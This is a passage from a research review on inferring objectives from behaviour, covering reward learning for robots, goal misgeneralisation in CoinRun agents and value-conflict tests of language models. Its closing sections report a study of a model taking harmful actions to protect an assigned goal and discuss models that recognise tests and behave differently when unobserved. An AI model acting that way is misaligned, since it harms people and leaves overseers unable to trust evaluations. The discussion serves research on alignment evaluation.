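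In an invented example, the car's owner may find one unit of closeness as bad as 1, 2 or 6 seconds of delay, and the car assigns each possibility equal probability. It can show her one of three gaps, which differ in how long merging behind would delay her. The table gives the expected regret in seconds.

| Delay from merging behind | If the car merges in front | If it merges behind | Lower of the two |
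|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The car picks the 3-second gap. If the owner merges behind, the correct candidate is 6, and if she merges in front, it is 1 or 2. The 1.5-second gap would also separate one candidate from the other two, so a rule based only on uncertainty would rate both gaps equally. The regret rule ranks the 3-second gap higher because a wrong guess there would cause more regret. Like the empty highway, the 8-second gap can't separate the candidates, since the owner would merge in front under all three.

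The robot can stop choosing new scenes once the expected regret is zero in every available environment. A policy's total reward is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the average of the candidate reward functions. Regret is never negative, so if its average is zero, it is zero under every candidate that still has some probability. The averaged reward function therefore leads to optimal behaviour in all these environments, provided that the person's own reward function is still among the candidates. A wrong behavioural model may have given that function almost no probability.

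The rule ignores mazes in which walls cut off every goal, because no policy can gain or lose much there. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this an advantage because they regard such mazes as uninformative, but Villin and colleagues found that a noisy agent's behaviour in an unsolvable maze can be informative. Regret measures how much the robot could lose in an environment, which does not always indicate how much the person's behaviour there would reveal.

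### Chosen environments against random ones

The first test used a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The robot could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it watched two runs by a simulated expert in each maze. When the maze stayed the same, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the robot never learned about the other two. The regret rule placed obstacles that sent the expert to goals the robot had not yet located. After three mazes, the robot had located all three goals and most of the lava. With random obstacles, the same goal usually remained the most attractive, and in a second version of the task even eight random mazes did not reveal all three. These results illustrate individual runs and are not averages over many mazes.

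The second test, which reported averages, used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that had to move forward, with environments that differed in gravity and body shape. Every learner saw 50 expert runs in total. The table shows how well the learned rewards worked in ten new environments, on a scale where 0 is the level of random actions and 100 is the expert's level. The last row is for a learner that copied the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

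| Source of the 50 runs | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Original environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Original environment only, copying | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and Swimmer but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah. The leads in the maze and Swimmer, of 18 and 16 points, are less than twice their standard errors. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, most of the benefit came from having several environments, not from choosing them. Swimmer is unusual because copying transferred well there and beat every method that inferred a reward.

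Villin and colleagues later compared the regret rule with their own rule, which looks for new information. In their test with near-duplicate and unusual environments, the loss was 0.20 when cycling through the set, 0.17 with the regret rule and 0.13 with the information rule (without its warm-up). When all the training environments were about equally different, the three methods performed almost equally well, with the regret rule slightly worse than the others. Careful selection therefore matters most when many of the available environments are redundant. The regret rule is also slow, because it must compute the best policy for many combinations of environment and candidate.

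### Scenes built around a disagreement

All the experts in these tests were simulated. Demonstrating a task many times is tiring for a person, and it is often easier to say which of two runs she prefers. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that designs both the scene and the two runs. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports tests of the idea in a grid world and on maps of real streets.

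CRED keeps a belief about the person's weights and prepares each question as follows:

1. Propose a scene, for example by changing which streets are grass and which are asphalt.
2. Draw sets of weights from the current belief and keep a few that differ as much as possible.
3. For each of these, compute the run that would be best in this scene if those weights were the true ones.
4. For every pair of runs, calculate how much the person's answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights, on average over her possible answers. Keep the best pair.
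5. Use this score to propose a more promising scene, and repeat. After a fixed number of rounds, show the person the best pair found in any scene.

CRED searches over scenes using Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the scores of untried scenes from those already tried. It chooses a scene and then the feedback within it, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, except that in CRED the learner makes these choices and does not know the true reward.

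Suppose a delivery robot thinks that its owner minds a patch of mud as much as either 2 or 6 extra steps. If going round takes 10 extra steps, the best run crosses the mud under both candidates, so the robot has no reason to ask which run the owner prefers. If going round takes 4 extra steps, the best run crosses the mud only under the first candidate. A perfectly consistent owner's answer would then identify the right candidate, giving the robot 1 bit of information. CRED assumes that people sometimes pick the worse run. With a gap of 2 steps between the runs, its formula gives an 88% chance of picking the better one, so the answer provides about 0.47 bits.

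In simulations with 10 artificial users, CRED's inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup over a table and 0.906 for street navigation. Removing either the scene design or the runs based on different candidate weights made learning slower or less accurate. Random scenes were also generally worse, except in navigation. Random runs in random scenes did well there, partly because they did not have to reach the goal and so showed more varied combinations of features.

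Tung and colleagues then tested their method against two alternatives on 25 people, who answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. In the tabletop task the robot had to avoid carrying coffee over electronics, and in the navigation task it had to avoid asphalt roads. One alternative used random runs in random scenes. The other used a fixed scene, with runs based on the robot's average belief plus some random variation. Results are reported as medians.

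| Measure | CRED | Random scenes | Fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage was significant in every comparison except accuracy against random scenes in the tabletop task. The lower workload is encouraging, because the most informative examples could easily have been the most confusing. Each of CRED's runs is a sensible plan for someone with certain preferences, which may be why people found them easier to compare than random ones.

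However, the study did not test CRED's way of generating runs with random scenes, so it cannot show how much the choice of scenes contributed for real users. The researchers also told participants what to prefer. The intended navigation reward penalised asphalt five times as heavily as path length, but the instructions, as described in the paper, named only things to avoid and gave no numbers. A high correlation therefore shows that the robot learned the instructed preferences, but not that it learned anyone's own trade-offs. Even with a high correlation, the robot could still make errors in close cases, where a slightly wrong ratio can reverse the choice.

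### Asking about the feature that the person neglected

Regret and information gain both treat a person's behaviour as evidence about every feature. But someone who guides a robot arm across a table with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate attention parameter βᵢ for each feature:

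P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ)).

Only the product of attention and weight affects the behaviour. While her attention to the laptop, β, is zero, any weight on it fits her demonstrations equally well, however many she gives.

The robot infers which features the person probably neglected by comparing how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies when simulated demonstrators pursue or ignore it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It treats these demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature.

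Twelve people tried this by moving a real Franka arm by hand. They knew that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions. Depending on the condition, the robot asked for a demonstration without comment, first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the neglected feature. The researchers supplied the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step.

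Performance improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available runs. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it performed the task first. The advantage of naming the feature was significant (p < 0.001) but small, and it came mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers analysed all three conditions as if the robot knew which feature each demonstration was about, the differences between them were no longer significant. This assumption was justified when the robot named the feature, because people then concentrated on that feature and let the others vary more.

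The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some people showed it how to keep a safe working distance, while others showed it how to stay as far away as possible. Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, and people disagreed about which one they liked best.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. A robot that treats the flawed demonstrations as reliable may start out confident that the laptop does not matter, and then have to use its first questions to correct this. The new method keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person attended to, discards what they suggested about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected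 features, so the most informative questions are about those. In simulations, this improved performance by an average of 13% after five questions.

Another 12 people tested the corrected starting belief and the spoken explanation, separately and together, with ten questions for each of two tasks. A simulated demonstrator had supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers again told the robot which feature was missing. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Workload was about 17 out of 100 with explanations and 25 without. These participants reported far less physical effort than the people who had moved the Franka arm (4 against 32), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

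Explanations can make a person's answers less informative about trade-offs. If she attends only to the laptop, she will prefer whichever run stays further from it, even if the cup tilts. The robot then learns that distance matters to her, but not how much tilting she would accept to increase it. For this reason, performance with explained questions rose and then fell in simulations with one neglected feature. Real people may balance the features anyway, but one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

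### From robots that learn to people who learn

A preference for one run over another gives the same inequality whether a robot or a person is making the inference. The 3-second gap that separates the owner's possible trade-offs would also separate a car's, so a car could use the regret rule to teach a passenger its objective. It would show her the scene in which acting on her current beliefs about that objective would lose the most.

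To do this, the car would need to know what the passenger believes. A robot that chooses scenes for itself can read its beliefs from memory, and it updates them with the same formula it used to choose the scene. A car that teaches has to guess both the passenger's beliefs and how she will change them. If it guesses wrong, the lesson may fail, as it did for the overcautious learners in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

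In the Franka study, participants who watched the arm perform the task often misidentified the objective it was neglecting, even though they knew all four. A short explanation that names the feature at stake might therefore help passengers too, for example if the car told them to watch how close it gets to other cars. CRED's pairs suggest also showing passengers what the car did beside what a more defensive car would have done. But the participants in these studies were expressing preferences that the researchers had given them, and were not asked to infer a robot's weights or predict its next choice.

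### Unrealistic choices in artificial scenes

A scene that a computer designs to expose a trade-off may be unlike anything the person has faced. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a paper on moral dilemmas, discusses the possibility that unusual scenarios bring out strategies people do not use in everyday life. The effect is not inevitable, since in earlier work the paper describes, people's judgements followed the usual pattern when the dilemmas involved lost jobs or damaged property instead of deaths.

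Economists have studied a related problem, *hypothetical bias*, which arises when people choose differently because nothing real depends on their choice. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Most of the health studies found little or no bias, but 12 of the 14 transport studies found a significant amount.

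Some of the review's findings are encouraging for methods that infer trade-offs. Many studies found that people overstated how much they would pay in total, or how often they would buy, but that the ratios between the things they valued were about right. The noise in people's choices also tends to differ between hypothetical and real settings, but a wrong noise parameter does not change the ratios.

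Hypothetical choices can distort ratios too. In one laboratory experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people valued waiting time 30% less when the waiting and the money were hypothetical. Drivers on a real toll road also paid substantially more to save time than hypothetical choices had suggested. The same problem would arise for the merging car in a simulator, where a delay does not make its owner late and a near miss cannot hurt her. Both weights could shrink, possibly by different factors. Pictures may also distort choices by making some features more noticeable than they would be in life.

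Working with a simulated robot may also change how people approach the task. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) compared the same kind of teamwork in virtual and real-world settings. They found a significant difference in workload, and differences in people's strategies, their mental models of the robots and the type of trust they had in them.

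Moving every question to a real robot is not a simple solution. Merker and colleagues used simulated runs because an arm that makes arbitrary movements can be dangerous. A safety filter would remove the danger, but the robot would then show only acceptable behaviour, and models trained on such data tend to score unacceptable behaviour too highly.

Choosing scenes automatically can make the bias worse, because the robot picks scenes where the candidate objectives predict different behaviour, without checking whether those scenes are plausible. It may then ask mostly strange questions, which people may answer by a different rule. Designers can restrict the robot to realistic scenes, but this may exclude the ones that distinguish the candidates. They can also hold back some ordinary situations and check whether the learned objective predicts what the person does in them. This check was not possible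 in the three user studies, because the researchers had told the participants what to want.

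## Trained goals in a game-playing agent and in language models

In most of the experiments so far, the true objective was known because researchers had written it down and the agent optimised it directly. Engineers who train a neural network by *reinforcement learning* also write down an objective, but they use it only to score the network's behaviour. Training adjusts the network until its scores are high. The resulting behaviour may fit a different objective that nobody wrote down just as well.

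### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, so seeking the coin and running to the end produced the same behaviour.

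Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

They compare the problem to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. The CoinRun training levels were uninformative because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in all of them. In IRL, this leaves an observer unable to tell which objective an agent has. In CoinRun, an agent pursuing either goal got the same training score, so the outcome depended on which goal was easier for the network to learn.

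When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and a higher share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A similar agent, trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner during training, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

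Moving the coin rules out one objective but leaves several others. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "go right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The training method also used a *critic*, a component that estimates how much more reward the agent will receive. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

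Before inferring an agent's goal, an observer also needs some reason to think it has one. Langosco and colleagues compare how well a run is explained by the pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of the agent. They tested this on constructed runs in a small grid world. The method gave runs that headed efficiently for the wrong cell a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and runs that mostly wandered at random a probability of about 7%.

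### What later work has added

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is aiming for the coin, because the coin is often in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 56%. The agent's behaviour after missing the coin was more revealing. It kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

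Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent's goal by asking a person one question. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, and their program generated two objectives that fitted the original training. A person could then compare a picture of success under each and pick the right one. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels. One answer was enough because the question came from levels where the two objectives favoured different behaviour. The company that owns the algorithm has not published it, and the paper reports tests only on this game.

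The share of informative levels an agent needs varies between environments. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in three grid worlds. With ordinary training, the agent needed about 1% in one and about 10% in the other two.

Their explanation is that training never reaches a perfect score. Suppose that the score on each level is between 0 and 1, and that the two goals require different behaviour in 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent.

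Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let training favour levels with high regret, much as Kleine Buening's robot chose its scenes. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training gives it more of those levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise within the available levels. In one maze, all the regret-based methods they tested learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training failed.

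These methods sometimes failed too. If informative levels almost never came up, the program had nothing to select. In a game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best achievable score and therefore the regret. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

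The coin experiment has become a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the underlying condition, goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

It may be possible to predict which goal an agent will acquire. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes, one after the other. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs. The agents chose fairly consistently, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 90% of the held-out pairs these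 scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on the details of the task.

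### Recovering a language model's reward

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's judgements of different answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who has only the finished language model could try to infer the reward from its answers.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They used a known reward for the training, then applied IRL as if they did not know it. They fitted a weighted sum of each model's internal features that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

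This accuracy measures how well the recovered rewards agree with the sentences' labels, not with the reward used in training. The recovered rewards classified slightly better than the original, so they cannot be exact copies of it. The learner also received text already sorted into non-toxic examples to prefer and toxic ones to avoid, and it could have learned much of the distinction from the sorting alone.

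The results for the larger model are a reason to suspect this. On one benchmark, RLHF reduced its probability of producing toxic text only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Such a small change in behaviour is hardly evidence of a strong aversion to toxicity, yet the reward recovered from this model was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model.

The study also found signs that the reward was not identifiable. The learner produced a new reward after each of its 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards performed similarly well but had very different values. Some gave high rewards to non-toxic sentences, while others gave large penalties to toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because it may reflect the range of human preferences. But all eight came from one training run, so their differences are not evidence about differences between people.

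Some of the variety in the recovered rewards may also come from harmless differences of scale or offset. The ambiguity matters if two recovered rewards rank the same pair of answers differently, such as a rude but accurate answer and a polite but useless one. A test that compares toxic with non-toxic sentences would not reveal such a disagreement.

### Learning from the difficult pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of answers that were difficult for the learner. For each prompt, they took one answer from a model before RLHF and one from the same model afterwards, and labelled the second as preferred. Each pair gives an inequality for the reward's weights, like those for the merging car.

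If every plausible set of weights already satisfies the inequality, the pair rules out none of them, like a merge into an empty lane. A pair that the learner's current weights score almost equally, or rank the wrong way round, rules out some plausible weights. Such pairs can therefore serve the same purpose as informative environments, such as the merges with delays of 2.8 and 3.2 seconds that pinned down a car's trade-off.

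Patel and colleagues call these pairs *failures*. Their method gives failures extra weight and requires the preferred answer to win by a larger margin. They present a proof that this shrinks the set of possible rewards, and conclude that it reduces non-identifiability.

The proof does not support that conclusion. Suppose weights of 1 and 2 put the right answer ahead by 0.5, and the stricter rule requires a margin of 1. Doubling the weights to 2 and 4 meets the rule and leaves the trade-off unchanged. Any weights that met the original margins can be scaled up like this, so the stricter rule excludes no trade-offs. It removes only the ambiguity of scale, which Amin and Singh regard as superficial. A second version of the proof shows that when failures carry a heavier penalty, fewer weights keep the total penalty below a fixed limit, but a heavier penalty on any pairs would have the same effect.

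The method adds no observations, so it cannot narrow the set of candidate rewards that fit the existing ones. Narrowing it would require new prompts on which the remaining candidates disagree.

Emphasising failures might still help a learner choose a better reward from the same set. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The first column shows how well the recovered reward separates preferred from rejected answers, where 1 is perfect. The second shows its distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and offset, so lower is better.

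| Method | Separation | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |

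The versions without labels separated the answers better than the standard methods but ended up further from the true reward, although Patel and colleagues write that these versions ended up closer. The two versions with labels came closer, but the labels gave them information that the standard methods lacked. The distances also varied more between repeated runs for all four new versions than for the standard methods, although reducing ambiguity should make them vary less.

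One possible reason for the larger distances is that difficult pairs may just be noisy. An answer given after RLHF can be worse than the one given before it, and the method then enforces the wrong ranking. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat ambiguity as error.

The recovered rewards were nevertheless useful. When the researchers used them to retrain another small model, its rate of toxic answers fell to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true one. But when the data contained few pairs contrasting a toxic answer with a non-toxic one, every method did badly, and the new one could do worse than the standard ones.

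### Putting two values in conflict

Researchers can also build the informative scenes themselves, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflicted, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user who has to address a company's board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

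Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model call scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores across models. Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. The scenarios were informative in that they separated models that might look alike in routine use.

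Where the models differed, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. But models from the same company could also differ on values such as social equity.

Models can disagree without having different goals. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. All five broke the specification in 1.1% of random scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. The researchers trace many such cases to principles that contradict each other or leave the answer open. Where the specification doesn't settle a trade-off, training gives the models no consistent signal about it, much as the CoinRun levels gave none about the coin.

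The scoring is a weak point, because Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales and was one of the twelve models. The scores also show which value a model favoured in a scene, but not how much of the other value it would have given up.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, came closer to measuring a trade-off. In their scenarios, a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal it has been given. They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They showed it many pairs of goals and asked which would be worse to lose, and many pairs of harms and asked which would be more severe. They used the answers to give each goal and each harm a score. Then they combined goals with harms and measured how strongly the model leaned towards harm or refusal.

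A simple sum of the two scores explained over half of the variation in held-out conflicts, though a substantial part remained unexplained. The model therefore behaved roughly as if it had the kind of weighted objective that IRL assumes, in which a more important goal makes harm more likely by a similar amount whatever the harm is.

The way the researchers presented a conflict also changed the result. Placing it in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, but the order of the conflicts from most to least risky stayed largely the same. The model made harmful choices more often when it had to respond by using a software tool, and less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox.

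The low rate of harm in the mailbox may not mean that the model usually refused. If a model does harm in 10 runs out of 100, it may have refused in the other 90, or it may have reached a decision in only 12 runs and chosen harm in 10 of them. Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates in their simulated workplaces came mostly from runs in which the model never reached either outcome. Such runs reveal little about the trade-off.

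### When a model recognises the test

Inference from these scenes assumes that a model acts in them as it would in real situations, but it may act differently if it recognises a test. A refusal is then consistent with an objective that counts the harm itself, or with one that counts only how an evaluator will judge the answer. These objectives lead to different behaviour when the model treats the situation as real and unobserved. An inspector who ignores the possibility that the model recognises tests has a wrong behavioural model, and more tests of the same kind will not correct it.

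The most informative tests may be the least realistic, as with the artificial scenes that robots design for people. A model in ordinary use rarely has to do serious harm to protect its goal, so it could recognise such an unusual scene as a test.

The shift towards refusal in Jaipersaud and Creager's fictional stories is consistent with the model having become more suspicious, but it could also have other causes, such as details that made the harm more vivid. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to keep the conflict the same and vary only the signs that the scenario is a test. Records of what a model did in the rare cases where its goals conflicted in real use would also help.

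### Whether there is one objective to find

IRL also assumes that a single objective produces all the behaviour. Brown and Young's agents came fairly close to meeting this assumption, but language models may not. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated priorities differed substantially from those their choices revealed, and in which their apparent consistency depended on how researchers asked.

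*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model filled in a standard values questionnaire and then answered 1,440 questions in which values conflicted. When values conflicted, all ten models gave tradition and care for people close by a higher relative priority than they had in the questionnaire, and nine gave conformity and power a lower one. Assigned roles had an even clearer effect. The same model favoured security when told to argue as a security official and privacy when told to argue as a civil-rights activist.

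A model that argues different sides in different roles may still have a stable objective, because a model that consistently did what its user asked would do the same. In that case, the instructions are part of the environment, and the objective includes a weight on following them. But an observer has to learn how the model's trade-offs change with its instructions, which takes far more observations than learning one fixed set of weights. If she has seen the model weigh security against privacy only under neutral instructions, she cannot predict what it will do once someone gives it a role.
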